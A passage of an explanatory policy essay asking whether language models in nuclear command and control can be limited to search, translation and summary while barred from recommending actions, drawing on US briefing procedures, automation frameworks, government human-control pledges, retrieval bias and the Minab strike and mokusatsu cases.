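# Can language models summarize nuclear crisis information without recommending what to do?

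## How a nuclear decision is briefed and where language models enter

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the people, procedures, sensors and networks that leaders use to receive warning, consult, decide and send orders about nuclear weapons. A language model is an AI system trained on large amounts of text to produce text in reply to text. Government offices have begun using these models to search files, translate messages and shorten reports, and some of that work may reach people who advise on nuclear weapons. Several nuclear-armed states have said that humans will decide whether to launch. Those pledges do not specify how much a machine may do before that decision, including whether a rule could let it summarize a crisis but forbid it to recommend a response. Judging such a rule requires some knowledge of how information reaches a leader.

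The United States is the usual example because it publishes more about its arrangements than other nuclear states do. Only the president can order the use of American nuclear weapons. According to the Congressional Research Service, which prepares analysis for Congress, the president may ask military leaders for advice but does not need their agreement, and neither they nor Congress can overrule the order. Other countries have different arrangements. In India, authority lies with a Political Council chaired by the prime minister and supported by an Executive Council, according to *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025).

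### A warning that leaves minutes

*All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) describes what would happen if an adversary launched ballistic missiles at the United States. Satellites detect the heat of the rocket engines almost at once and pass the data to ground stations. The stations send it to the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) in Colorado, which the United States and Canada run together; Strategic Command (STRATCOM) in Omaha, which is responsible for nuclear forces; and the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon. Warning teams at NORAD and STRATCOM then tell their commanders how confident they are that the attack is real. A radio report from Ideastream Public Media (2017), which drew on the nuclear-command specialist Bruce Blair, put the time for that judgement at three minutes.

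If confidence is high enough, a conference call begins. The first advisers to join check the warning against whatever intelligence they have. More senior people then join, and finally the president. In a massive surprise attack, officers would probably skip most of these steps and bring in the president immediately. The STRATCOM commander would then probably brief the president on the strike options.

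Ground radars can detect the missiles in mid-flight about ten minutes after launch. Radars and infrared satellites rely on different physical principles, so agreement between them is much better evidence of an attack than either alone. A president under pressure may decide before the radar data arrive.

The options come from the "black book", a set of preplanned strikes in the briefcase that a military aide carries near the president at all times. The book was once a heavy volume of war plans, but officials cut it to a short list after Jimmy Carter complained that nobody could use it quickly. A former aide to Bill Clinton likened the list to a "Denny's breakfast menu". The president can choose from the list, wait, or ask STRATCOM to devise a new option, which planners call adaptive planning. To order a strike, the president proves his identity with a personal code, and the Pentagon centre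 then sends the order to the launch crews.

The Congressional Research Service notes that missiles from Russian territory would take around 30 minutes to arrive, and missiles from submarines near the coast might take half that. Detecting the attack, assessing it and launching a response would use up much of this time. Some analysts estimate that the president would have less than ten minutes to absorb the information, review the options and decide.

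A president with ten minutes to decide can't read much, and other people have already condensed nearly everything the president hears into a level of confidence in the warning, a likely point of impact and a list of response options. A language model would have little to write at that stage. If it influenced the decision, it would be because somebody had used it earlier to work on the plans behind those options or on the intelligence that made the warning seem plausible.

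### A crisis that leaves days

The system developed around the threat of a surprise attack, but a nuclear decision could also come at the end of a long crisis. A conventional war might escalate, or an adversary might launch a limited strike. Bombers can leave their bases early and submarines may survive an attack, so a president could delay a response. A president could also consider using nuclear weapons first. Peter Feaver, whom Knight-Boyle quotes, separates cases in which "the military wakes up the president" from those in which the president wakes up the military. Shanahan, a retired general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, writes in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025) that leaders may have days or weeks to deliberate in some scenarios.

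With that much time, advisers work from different material. A satellite can show that a missile has left its silo, but not what a foreign leader intends by moving troops or making a threat. To judge intent, advisers depend on intelligence assessments, commanders' reports, statements in foreign languages and messages from allies. Staff in several offices select and shorten this material on its way up. STRATCOM also has time to write options that are not in the black book. A language model could be useful at almost every step, so the slow crisis is the harder test for any rule about what it may do.

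Long before computers wrote briefings, a written briefing shaped a nuclear decision without setting out a choice and recommending one side. On 25 April 1945 Harry Truman, president for less than two weeks, read a memorandum by General Leslie Groves, the director of the project to build the atomic bomb. The memo took the form of a progress report with a plan of operations. But in its first sentence Groves assumed that the bomb would help to win the war and save American lives, and a later passage described the target as one that "was always expected to be Japan". Knight-Boyle argues that the memo presented the bomb's use as settled, and cites historians who hold that Truman inherited the decision more than he made it. Knight-Boyle also points out that Truman could still have stopped the bombing.

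### Five functions, and the text in them

US doctrine divides nuclear command into five functions. The definitions below follow Shanahan, and the last column shows how much each function depends on written language.

| Function | What it covers | Role of written text |
|---|---|---|
| Force management | Assigning, training, deploying, maintaining and supplying nuclear forces | Large: maintenance records, schedules, supply documents |
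| Planning | Developing and changing plans for nuclear use | Very large: presidential guidance, target plans, legal review |
| Situation monitoring | Collecting, assessing and passing on information about forces, possible targets and world events | Mixed: intelligence reports are text, radar and infrared data are not |
| Decision-making | Assessment, review and consultation about nuclear use | Mixed: briefing papers and lists of options, then mostly speech |
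| Force direction | Carrying out decisions to execute, terminate, destroy or disable | Small: short orders in a fixed format |

Planning deserves more attention than it usually gets in this debate. It starts with a classified document in which the president states what nuclear forces should achieve if deterrence fails. The secretary of defense turns this into more detailed guidance, which the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff turns into instructions for commanders. Military planners then choose targets and match weapons to them, while lawyers check the results against the law of armed conflict. The resulting options go into the black book. A misleading summary early in the process could affect those options years later, and the president could not notice this during a ten-minute briefing.

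The functions are also less distinct than the table suggests. Cortino and Murphy (2026), in *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*, warn that in a crisis the functions "will blur together" as leaders try to reconcile conflicting inputs under time pressure. Decision-support systems also blur them. This software supplies a person with information, assessments or advice, while the person keeps the formal decision. According to Saltini and colleagues, such systems merge sensor data, intelligence reports and live communications into one picture, which commanders use to weigh the risks and benefits of possible actions. Because information and advice already appear together, a rule that allows AI in monitoring but bars it from decision-making would have to separate functions that the military has spent years combining.

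The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites an estimate of 250 ground, space and airborne systems in the US nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) architecture. Most of these systems serve conventional missions as well as nuclear ones, so a tool installed for ordinary military work can become part of NC3.

### What a language model does with a document

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Developers first train it to predict the next token across a very large body of writing, then train it further to follow instructions. To produce text, the model computes how probable each possible next token is given the text so far, selects one, adds it to the text and repeats. It uses this same process to search, translate and summarize.

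When a language model is used to search documents, a second program normally finds the relevant passages. This program converts every stored passage into a long list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. It converts the user's request in the same way and returns the passages whose lists are most similar, a step called retrieval. The language model then writes its answer from those passages, so it never receives a document that the retrieval program ranks too low.

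To translate text, a language model generates text in the second language that fits the original. When a phrase has two possible meanings, the translation normally gives only one, and a reader who does not know the original language cannot see that there was another. To summarize, the model generates a shorter text under an instruction to keep what matters. The basic process has no separate step that scores each fact for importance or records what was left out, though engineers can add such checks. Models can also confabulate, which the Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* describes as generating false content and presenting it with confidence.

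One model can do all of these jobs. A system that summarizes forty diplomatic cables can also rank four possible replies if the user asks. Somebody would have to build a system that can only summarize, or restrict a general model to that task.

The person reading a model's summary may also show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking or to miss what it leaves out. Shanahan expects this bias to be worst when time is short, the facts are ambiguous and people are under extreme stress, conditions typical of a nuclear crisis.

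### What the public record shows for 2025 and 2026

Automation in nuclear command is decades old, and most of what outsiders can document does not involve language models. Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, describe the AI then entering NC3 as narrow, meaning that each tool does one defined task. Missile-warning software uses fixed rules to identify a launch and sends the result to human operators. A NORAD program called Pathfinder merges data from more than 300 sensors into a single picture. Mishra and Reiner also list translation as a supporting use, but they give no detail about the software or the documents. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, still describes the warning system as semi-automated, with people interpreting the output. Agahi also reports that the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit plans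 technology to combine satellite, radar and other intelligence data and find connections that analysts might miss.

STRATCOM's own statements about AI have changed faster. The Pentagon's 2018 review of nuclear policy did not mention AI directly. By 2025, the command's annual statement to Congress had a section on AI and nuclear command, control and communications. In the next statement, dated 17 March 2026, its commander, Admiral Richard Correll, wrote that "AI and ML [machine learning] are now integral to USSTRATCOM's mission" (quoted in Kimball 2026, *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*).

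Correll's statement is good evidence that AI has become routine at the headquarters that briefs the president on strike options, but it does not establish that a language model helps to write those briefings. He was referring to the analysis and interpretation of "vast data streams", a phrase that would cover a program for filtering radar signals as well as a language model that condenses intelligence reports. STRATCOM's mission also extends beyond nuclear weapons to supplying surveillance and intelligence to other commands.

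Correll was more guarded in a June interview in DefenseScoop's *Combatant commands generating war plans 'faster and sooner' with AI* (2026). He said the command would be "very deliberate" about the technology it employs for nuclear capabilities and would keep a human in the loop. General Randall Reed of Transportation Command, which moves US forces around the world, said AI lets his staff generate options for Correll sooner, so that Correll can develop his own options faster. The options Reed described concern aircraft and supplies, but they are machine-generated and enter the nuclear command's planning from outside it.

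Experts disagree about how far integration has gone. In September 2025 Shanahan saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its NC3 systems or its formal decision procedures. Two months earlier, Saltini and colleagues had called it highly likely that cutting-edge AI was already being integrated. They cited STRATCOM's statements and work by two AI companies. OpenAI had agreed to let cleared researchers at the Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia laboratories test its models, and Anthropic had a classified project with the Department of Energy to evaluate its model Claude in the nuclear domain. The laboratory work is weak support because those laboratories design and maintain warheads and do not brief presidents during a crisis. Part of the disagreement is about what counts as AI, since Shanahan's statement can hardly include the rule-based warning software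 that Mishra and Reiner count.

Later evidence mostly supports Shanahan's view on direct use. Scharre and Depp (2026) report in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* that AI in nuclear operations was "taking a back seat" at the Pentagon in June 2026. They write that the department was focusing its AI work on planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work, and had used AI for intelligence analysis and planning in the war with Iran. TechRadar's *America's Minuteman III missiles could reach 80 years* reported in August that the Air Force is also interested in AI for maintenance and wants a single AI interface for data now spread across some 60 disconnected systems.

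The text in a nuclear briefing comes from intelligence and planning offices. Shanahan regards indirect integration as "all but certain" and thinks general-purpose language models may be a more immediate risk than their distance from the weapons suggests. Federal agencies were already piloting them in 2025. For example, an analyst might use a model to condense foreign press coverage for a regional report that never mentions nuclear weapons. A second office might cite the report, and a sentence from it could end up in a paper on an adversary's intentions after everyone has forgotten that the wording came from a model. Shanahan wants national security leaders to require disclosure whenever generative AI has contributed to an assessment that supports nuclear options, and warns that decision-makers may otherwise not know that it has shaped their view of events.

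The president's guidance on nuclear use is classified, although Congress receives an unclassified description of it. The details of the companies' work with the laboratories are also classified. Published documents don't show which language models, if any, STRATCOM's staff use on papers that contribute to a nuclear briefing, what instructions those models receive, or whether an officer reading a summary would know that a model had written it.

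## What the proposed rule permits and forbids

Under the proposed rule, a language model may search for, translate and summarize material for people who advise on or make nuclear decisions, but it may not recommend an action to them, either by naming the best one or by ranking several by merit.

The rule applies only to the model, which may not add advice of its own. An officer who reads a machine-written summary may recommend whatever they like. The model may also pass on advice that already appears in the documents. If an ambassador urges restraint in a cable, a summary that omitted this would be poor.

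### The case for the rule

The rule seems to allow most of what officials want from AI. In 2024 General Anthony Cotton, then the commander of STRATCOM, said that advanced systems "can inform us faster and more efficiently", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI 'Will Enhance' Nuclear Command and Control, Says STRATCOM Boss*. He was worried about an overwhelming flow of sensor data. In a slow crisis, the comparable flow is of cables, intercepted messages and foreign news. A model can get through far more of this material than a staff can, and it doesn't have to suggest a response to do so.

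A ban on recommendations also protects the judgement of the people in charge. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) describes a risk that officials will gradually mistake a machine's suggestions for their own judgement. If the model proposes no response to the crisis, somebody on the staff has to think of one and defend it.

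Another argument for the rule is that summaries are easier to check than advice. A reader with enough time can compare a summary with its sources, but Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht (2025) point out in *Integrators at War* that nobody can establish afterwards whether advice to start a war was right, because nobody can know what would have happened otherwise. However, their example of an output that is nearly impossible to prove wrong is an AI interpretation of an adversary's troop movements. That is an assessment and contains no recommendation, so the argument supports a stricter rule that also forbids the model from judging what the facts mean.

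Finally, "no recommendations" is simple enough to put in a staff manual or a joint statement, and it is more concrete than the language governments use now. The US Defense Department's 2012 definition of a human "in the loop" describes a weapon that needs a person to select and authorize its targets, and it is hard to see how that applies to a paragraph of text. In 2024, Russia objected to putting terms such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements because, it argued, international law does not clearly define them. A list of forbidden outputs might at least avoid that objection.

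No government appears to have adopted the rule. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, last reviewed in July 2026, collects statements by seven nuclear-armed states, and none of those statements permits summaries while forbidding recommendations. The association finds no agreed limits on the use of AI tools in nuclear operations, and no active talks among the major nuclear states on how to implement the human-in-the-loop principle.

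Cotton drew a different line, saying that AI would enhance decisions but must never make them. That limit would allow a model to recommend a specific strike to the president, as long as the president gave the order.

### Four stages and eight outputs

Engineers were dividing up this kind of work long before language models existed. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, offered a framework for deciding which functions to automate and how far. They separated four stages:

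- **Information acquisition:** gathering, sorting and displaying raw material.
- **Information analysis:** combining items, drawing inferences and making predictions.
- **Action selection:** proposing, comparing or choosing possible actions.
- **Action implementation:** carrying out the chosen action.

An aircraft's collision-avoidance system illustrates the stages. Detecting another plane is acquisition, and calculating that the two paths will cross is analysis. Telling the pilot to climb is action selection, and climbing without the pilot would be implementation. Designers can automate each stage to a different degree. The proposed rule would allow a great deal of automation in acquisition and none in action selection or implementation, but it is vague about analysis.

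Suppose that an adversary has moved a missile brigade towards a border. The table places eight things that a model could produce about it.

| Output | Example | Stage | Under the rule | Is the placement disputed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search hits | Twelve cables that mention the brigade | Acquisition | Permitted | Hardly, though the order of the hits is a judgement of relevance |
| Translation | A foreign minister's speech in English | Acquisition | Permitted | Sometimes, because an ambiguous phrase needs interpretation |
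| Extract | Three sentences copied from the cables | Acquisition | Permitted | Hardly, though somebody could dispute the selection |
| Summary | One paragraph covering forty cables | Acquisition and analysis | Permitted | Yes |
| Threat assessment | "The brigade is probably preparing to fire" | Analysis | Unclear | Yes |
| Option list | "Wait, send a warning, disperse the bombers, strike" | Action selection | Unclear | Yes |
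| Ranked options | The same list with the best option first | Action selection | Forbidden | No |
| Endorsed option | "Disperse the bombers" | Action selection | Forbidden | No |

The difficulty is in the middle three rows. Shortening a single cable is close to acquisition. But forty cables seldom agree, and a paragraph that combines them will usually give some accounts more weight than others, which is analysis. That analysis can easily become a threat assessment. "The brigade has moved its fuel trucks forward" could appear next to "the brigade is preparing to fire", and a hurried reader might not notice that only the first is a report.

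A literal reading of "do not recommend" would allow an option list, because the list doesn't endorse any option. But under the four-stage model, listing options is already a low level of automated action selection, which is a reason to forbid it. Parasuraman and colleagues included a ten-level scale of automation on which suggesting one option is only two levels above offering a complete set of alternatives, with narrowing the set to a few in between.

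Other schemes divide the work differently. *Algorithms in the court*, which surveys people's views on automating judicial decisions, puts filtering and prioritizing under acquisition and prediction under analysis. Under a rule based on that scheme, a model could decide what an official sees first, and this would not count as analysis. Müller and colleagues sort AI's contributions to war decisions by the seniority of the person who would otherwise do the work. Junior staff spot vehicles in images, trained analysts find patterns in movements or communications, and senior analysts write probable scenarios, perhaps with recommended actions. Because scenarios and recommendations are both at the top level of this scheme, the proposed rule would permit part of a senior analyst's job and forbid another part.

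"Summarize but do not recommend" could mean two quite different rules. A broad reading lets the model do anything short of naming actions, including assessing the threat, while a narrow one lets it only find, translate and shorten information. The difference matters for the case above because much of the promised speed comes from analysis, which only the broad reading clearly permits. The argument from checking, however, works only for the narrow reading.

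Jamieson and Skraaning, who study how operators work with automation, agree with an earlier critic that stage-based frameworks like this one may not describe what people do in complex systems. The stages are useful for labelling a language model's output, but you can't predict from the label alone how much that output will influence the officer who reads it.

### The promise about "informing and executing"

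In 2022 France, the United Kingdom and the United States made a commitment that covers the information behind a nuclear decision. In a working paper submitted to a review conference of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, they promised to keep humans in control of, and involved in, "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" about nuclear use. Shanahan notes that the paper does not mention AI. The US Nuclear Posture Review of October 2022 expressed the same idea as keeping a human "in the loop".

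*Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (Su, Chernavskikh and Wan, 2025) traces the later history of this sentence. The United States included it in the February 2023 draft of a declaration on military AI but removed it before the launch in November, because consultations with allies suggested that the subject needed "much more discussion". According to Su, Wan and colleagues, some officials from states without nuclear weapons had a more basic objection, that a promise of human control might seem to legitimize a human decision to use the weapons. The wording returned in September 2024 in the Blueprint for Action, a non-binding document produced by a summit in South Korea on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). More than 60 countries endorsed it, including France, Pakistan, the United Kingdom and the United States. China attended the summit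 but did not endorse the document.

The promise applies to informing a decision, so it covers a summary written for a president if the summary is critical to that decision. This holds even when the summary contains no advice.

The promise does not necessarily forbid machine-written summaries. It requires human control and involvement in critical actions, but states have not specified which actions those are or how much involvement is enough. A strict interpretation would require a person to write the summary or check each statement against its source, while a loose one would only require someone to read it. The loose interpretation is hard to defend because a president who reads the briefing before deciding would already satisfy it. The word "informing" would then add almost nothing to a promise about the decision alone.

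On the strict interpretation, the proposed rule would narrow the 2022 commitment if it let summaries reach advisers unchecked. But it would also ban models from ranking strike options, which the commitment allows as long as officers control the process and review the result. Governments that replaced the commitment with the rule would therefore gain protection against machine advice but lose some protection against bad information. If they added the rule to the commitment, they would have both protections.

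The 2022 working paper also commits the three governments to procedures that give leaders enough time in a crisis to gather information and consider courses of action. This helps the advocates of AI, because a tool that reduced the time leaders spend reading could help the governments keep that commitment. The same tool could also make it harder for them to keep their promise about human control.

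Other American statements use similar words but differ in scope. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, quotes a White House prohibition on AI that agencies intend to use to remove the human "in the loop" from actions critical to informing and executing the president's nuclear decisions. This wording depends heavily on intent. An office that installs a summarizer to save time does not intend to remove anyone, even if the analyst who used to write the summaries stops reading the cables. Congress used even narrower wording in the defence authorization act for fiscal year 2025, which asked for "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President". That leaves out everything that happens before the president decides.

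In May 2026, the Trump administration restored the word "informing" in its national report for the next treaty review conference. The report said that the United States would in all cases retain a human in the loop "for informing and executing the President's decisions", but it dropped the earlier phrase "all actions critical to". The omission could widen the commitment, since officials can no longer exempt a summary by calling it uncritical. It could also weaken the commitment, because one human in the briefing process might now be enough, whereas the earlier wording required human involvement in every critical action. The Arms Control Association treats the new sentence as a reaffirmation of the old policy, which may be all the administration intended.

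Joe Biden and Xi Jinping made a much narrower statement in November 2024, when they met and affirmed the need for human control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons". A model could summarize the crisis, assess the threat, list the responses and recommend one without either government breaking its word, as long as a human then decided. India's statement of February 2026, that "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control", allows about as much. China and India have made no promise about information for the proposed rule to narrow, so it would be a new restriction for them.

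### Faster intelligence and hidden influence

In January 2025, at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, two specialists debated a limited use of AI in nuclear command. According to Breaking Defense's *ChatNC3*, neither wanted a machine to decide on a launch. They disagreed about whether AI should process incoming intelligence on a possible attack to give people more time to think.

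Sarah Mineiro, a former Pentagon official and congressional staffer who had also worked at the defence company Anduril, argued for using AI to recognize patterns, classify objects and determine flight paths more quickly. She said that when missiles are on the way, every minute officers spend working out what is happening leaves one less for the decision, so faster analysis would "expand the decision space" for the human. If the military already trusted AI to analyse satellite images and intercepted messages, she saw no reason not to use it for these tasks.

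Paul Scharre, who had led the Pentagon working group on autonomy in weapons, argued against it. Nobody has data from a nuclear war to train a system on, and Scharre expected AI to fail "catastrophically" when a crisis differed from anything in its training. He pointed out that self-driving cars still sometimes drive into parked vehicles despite having abundant data. He thought the most insidious failure would be a system that performed well in peacetime, won its operators' trust and then went wrong in the first real emergency.

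Mineiro's strongest examples concern sensors, but language models have little to do with calculating a missile's path. Her argument applies to text only in a slower crisis, when saving time matters less. Scharre's claim that AI can't adapt to new situations was too broad, and models have improved a great deal since he made it. But a version of his point about data still holds. Researchers can use plenty of documents to test whether a model summarizes accurately, but there have been very few nuclear crises they could use to test whether it keeps the detail that turns out to matter.

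Scharre's objection applies to the half of the rule that permits AI. If he is right that AI is too unreliable to process warning intelligence, a ban on recommendations does not address the problem.

Shanahan writes that automated launch is the gravest danger but is well understood and "relatively easy to proscribe". He considers it harder to deal with systems outside nuclear command that shape what leaders believe about a crisis. One model might help to define the problem for an intelligence team while another program picks out objects in satellite images. Each could reinforce an error in the other, and the leader would see two apparently separate pieces of evidence supporting the same conclusion. In a crisis there may be no time to ask how AI contributed to either. Shanahan judged the language models of 2025 too "brittle, skewed, and opaque" for intelligence analysis that supports nuclear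 decisions.

Cotton shared part of this concern despite his enthusiasm, and in the same 2024 speech he called for research into the "indirect integration of AI into nuclear decision-making processes". Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, "war"*, write that AI already contributes indirectly to decisions about going to war through intelligence collection and analysis. They expect it to contribute more directly soon, through both automated defence systems and decision-support systems. Automated defence systems could in some situations start a conflict without a human decision, whereas decision-support systems would offer predictions or recommendations and leave the final decision to humans.

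Commercial products make the two kinds of help hard to separate. Erskine and Miller describe Defense Llama, a version of Meta's language model that Scale AI adapted for national security work. Scale AI has promoted it both for planning military operations and for understanding an adversary's vulnerabilities. A buyer who wanted only the analysis would have to block or forbid its use for planning.

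Shanahan's argument exposes a weakness in banning only recommendations. A president can recognize a recommendation as advice and ask who disagrees with it, but a slanted summary changes what the president takes the facts to be, so there may be nothing obvious to disagree with. However, Shanahan's argument rests on how such systems could interact, and he reports no case in which a model's summary distorted a nuclear assessment. He also warns that enforcing a ban on what advanced AI must not do will be far harder than directing it to specific tasks. If so, permitting only a short list of tasks would be safer than letting models provide any information as long as they don't make recommendations.

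## Search and translation: what is found and how it is worded

Neither search nor translation produces advice, and both start from existing documents, so almost anyone would permit them. In a slow crisis the staff could hardly manage without them, because the cable that matters may be among millions of files, in a language that nobody in the room can read. But a search determines which few passages an official reads, and a translation replaces a foreign government's words with others.

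### How a search picks its passages

A retrieval program starts by cutting every document into passages, often of a few hundred words each. The list of numbers it makes for each passage is a vector, usually with hundreds or thousands of entries. The program compares the request's vector with every passage's by a measure called cosine similarity:

cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (|q| × |d|)

Here q is the request's vector and d is the passage's. The program computes q · d by multiplying the corresponding numbers in the two vectors and adding the results, and |q| and |d| are the vectors' lengths. The score is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The program returns the k passages with the highest scores, and an engineer has usually set k in advance. If a language model then writes an answer from those passages, engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation. Mishra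 and Reiner expect it to let AI systems draw on more text than a model can process at once.

Suppose an archive on country X holds ten passages and k is 3. In this invented example, each vector has only three numbers, which measure how much the text concerns an attack, missile units and ordinary peacetime business. (The numbers in real vectors have no such labels.) One officer searches for "signs that X is preparing a strike", which becomes (3, 1, 0). A colleague searches for "what are X's missile units doing", which becomes (0, 3, 1).

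| Passage | Vector | Score for "preparing a strike" | Score for "missile units" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. An informant says X's leaders have approved a strike | (4, 0, 0) | **0.95** | 0.00 |
| 2. Warheads leave a storage site under guard | (3, 2, 0) | **0.96** | 0.53 |
| 3. Fuel trucks reach the northern missile brigade | (2, 3, 0) | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| 4. State television threatens "a crushing blow" | (3, 0, 1) | **0.90** | 0.10 |
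| 5. The northern brigade begins an exercise announced in March | (0, 3, 2) | 0.26 | **0.96** |
| 6. Two launchers return to barracks | (0, 3, 1) | 0.30 | **1.00** |
| 7. Half the brigade's launchers are under repair | (0, 2, 1) | 0.28 | **0.99** |
| 8. The army calls up medical reservists | (2, 0, 1) | 0.85 | 0.14 |
| 9. The foreign minister offers talks on the border | (1, 0, 3) | 0.30 | 0.30 |
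| 10. The defence budget rises by 4% | (0, 1, 3) | 0.10 | 0.60 |

For the strike request and passage 2, the multiplication gives 3×3 + 1×2 + 0×0 = 11. The lengths are √10 and √13, so the score is 11/√130, or about 0.96.

The officer who asked about a strike reads about warheads being moved, an approved attack and a threat made on television. The colleague who asked about missile units reads that some launchers have returned to base, that others are under repair and that X announced its exercise in March. The two lists share no passages. Neither officer learns that X has offered talks or reads about the fuel trucks, although the passage on the trucks is equally close to both requests.

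Every passage the two officers read is genuine, and the software has recommended nothing. Yet they could enter the same meeting with opposite views of what X is doing. Neither would have any reason to suspect that relevant passages were missing, because three results look the same on a screen however many passages the program discarded.

A human archivist who knew about the exercise would probably have mentioned it, even though the officer's question about a strike was arguably loaded. The cosine formula does not score a passage higher for contradicting the request. Some newer systems have the language model run several differently worded searches before it answers. This would help here, but the model would then be choosing what to look up about X, which is harder to describe as clerical work.

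A search program that cuts documents into passages can also separate a statement from its context. A report might say that a brigade has fuelled its launchers and explain a page later that this was for an exercise. If the cut falls between the two statements, a search can return the first without the second. Engineers often let neighbouring passages overlap, but that only helps when the statements are close together.

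### How readers respond to ranked results

The order of search results can influence people even when no results are missing. The best-known evidence is from 2015, when Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson published five experiments with 4,556 participants in the United States and India. In the early experiments, Americans read about two candidates for prime minister of Australia. They could all open the same 30 web pages, but the search engine put pages that favoured one candidate at the top for some participants and at the bottom for others. Biased rankings shifted the preferences of undecided voters by 20% or more, and many participants did not notice the bias.

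*Can You Tell Me?* (2026), a review of research on web search, notes that this effect is strongest among people without firm prior opinions. It also reports that when search engines answer a question directly, users like the answer and give it a lot of attention, but then explore the other results less. This finding is more relevant to language models than the one about rankings, because models normally give direct answers.

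Listing the sources under the answer may not fix this. *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025) describes a large randomized experiment with Americans, who on average trusted AI search less than ordinary search. Adding links and citations, even wrong ones, raised their trust in AI search. Provenance, a record that lets a reader trace each statement to its source, therefore protects an official only if somebody opens the source, and may otherwise increase trust in a wrong answer.

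Most people also seem to assume that a search tool should be neutral. In workshops for *All Eyes on the Ranker* (2026), participants treated freedom from bias as a basic requirement of ranked results. They also wanted to understand and change the ranking criteria, which few search tools allow.

The participants in these experiments were members of the public, not intelligence staff. An analyst who has followed X for ten years should be harder to sway than an undecided voter reading about Australian politics. The experiments are a better guide to how an official two levels above the analyst would respond, if that official took over the subject last month and has no settled view of X.

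An agency could measure how its own tool ranks documents by adapting a method researchers have used on web pages. *The Popular Get More Popular* (2026) tests whether language models rank a page differently when its brand changes. For each of 24 questions, four models ranked five pages, including one target page. The researchers gave the target five different signatures and four different texts, and rotated the pages so that each appeared in every position equally often. They used ten orders and ran each twice, for a total of 38,400 rankings. The design separates the effect of who appears to have written a page from the effect of what it says. An agency could do the same with an old cable by changing only the name of the embassy that sent it and checking whether its rank changes.

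### Old files and the school in Minab

Cosine similarity doesn't depend on a document's age, so a ten-year-old description of a naval base scores as well today as it did when it was new. Engineers can filter documents by date or raise the scores of newer ones, but either method can favor a recent document over a more accurate older one.

A strike on a school in the Iranian city of Minab on 28 February 2026 is the most serious recent case in which outdated files appear to have contributed to a military disaster. The strike involved conventional targeting, not nuclear command, and it is unknown what role, if any, a language model played.

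Airwars (2026), a group that investigates civilian casualties, counts at least 157 people killed in the attack and has identified 123 children among them. The evidence that the United States was responsible is strong, but the US government has been slow to admit it. 95.5 WSB's *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago* (2026), an Associated Press report, says that at least one US missile hit the school and that the administration had not directly accepted blame. According to Airwars, by June the government had said only that the attack "correlated" with American strikes on a nearby base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, reports that the Pentagon had still not released its findings in late November.

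Explanations of why it happened come from press reports, most of which rely on unnamed officials. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* retells a Los Angeles Times account in which an intelligence analyst noticed in 2019 that a building on the US list of Iranian naval facilities had changed. The analyst recorded this in a digital tool that had no link to the official target database, a 1980s system that still depends heavily on manual entry. Staff reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody corrected the database. Cohen's sources in CNN's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* say instead that the databases did contain warnings that intelligence on possible targets was badly out of date, and that senior commanders bypassed them for "expediency" at the start of the war.

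Both accounts could be true, because a general warning that a file is old is different from a note that this particular building has changed. But they point to different remedies. No search program, however well it ranks results, can return a note from a system it isn't connected to, so the Los Angeles Times account supports connecting the databases. Some targeting specialists quoted there also want software to compare target files with public services such as Google Maps, so that people can review any mismatch. The proposed rule would let a model make that comparison, which might have saved the school. It would have helped much less if commanders were already disregarding warnings. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm whom O'Connor interviewed, says such deaths often result from "false assumptions that go unchallenged" and that AI could simply speed up the error.

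Reports conflict about AI's role. The Decoder writes that Anthropic's model Claude, inside a targeting platform called the Maven Smart System, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven to identify points of interest, and that investigators had looked into whether AI was to blame. Newser's *Human Error, Not AI, Blamed in Iran School Strike* (2026) cites the news site Semafor, whose sources blamed people. O'Connor lists over-reliance on AI among the causes given in press reports. The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, did not know what role Claude had played.

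In an article on nuclear warning, Agahi cites Minab as an example of the danger of relying on AI-generated assessments without verifying the underlying intelligence. The public evidence that officials failed to verify old intelligence is fairly good, but there is little evidence that they relied on an AI-generated assessment of the school. Even so, outdated intelligence alone is a concern for a search tool in a nuclear headquarters. A site that X once used as a command post might now be a hospital, and a model could find, translate and cite the old description perfectly.

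### "Mokusatsu", July 1945

The standard cautionary tale about translation in a nuclear crisis concerns the Japanese word *mokusatsu*. On 26 July 1945 the United States, Britain and China issued the Potsdam Declaration, which called on Japan to surrender or face "prompt and utter destruction". Two days later Japan's prime minister, Kantaro Suzuki, told reporters that his government would *mokusatsu* the declaration. Depending on the context, the word can mean to withhold comment, to ignore something or to treat it with silent contempt. Japan's official news agency translated it as "ignore" for its English service, and American newspapers reported that Japan had rejected the ultimatum. The United States dropped an atomic bomb on Hiroshima on 6 August.

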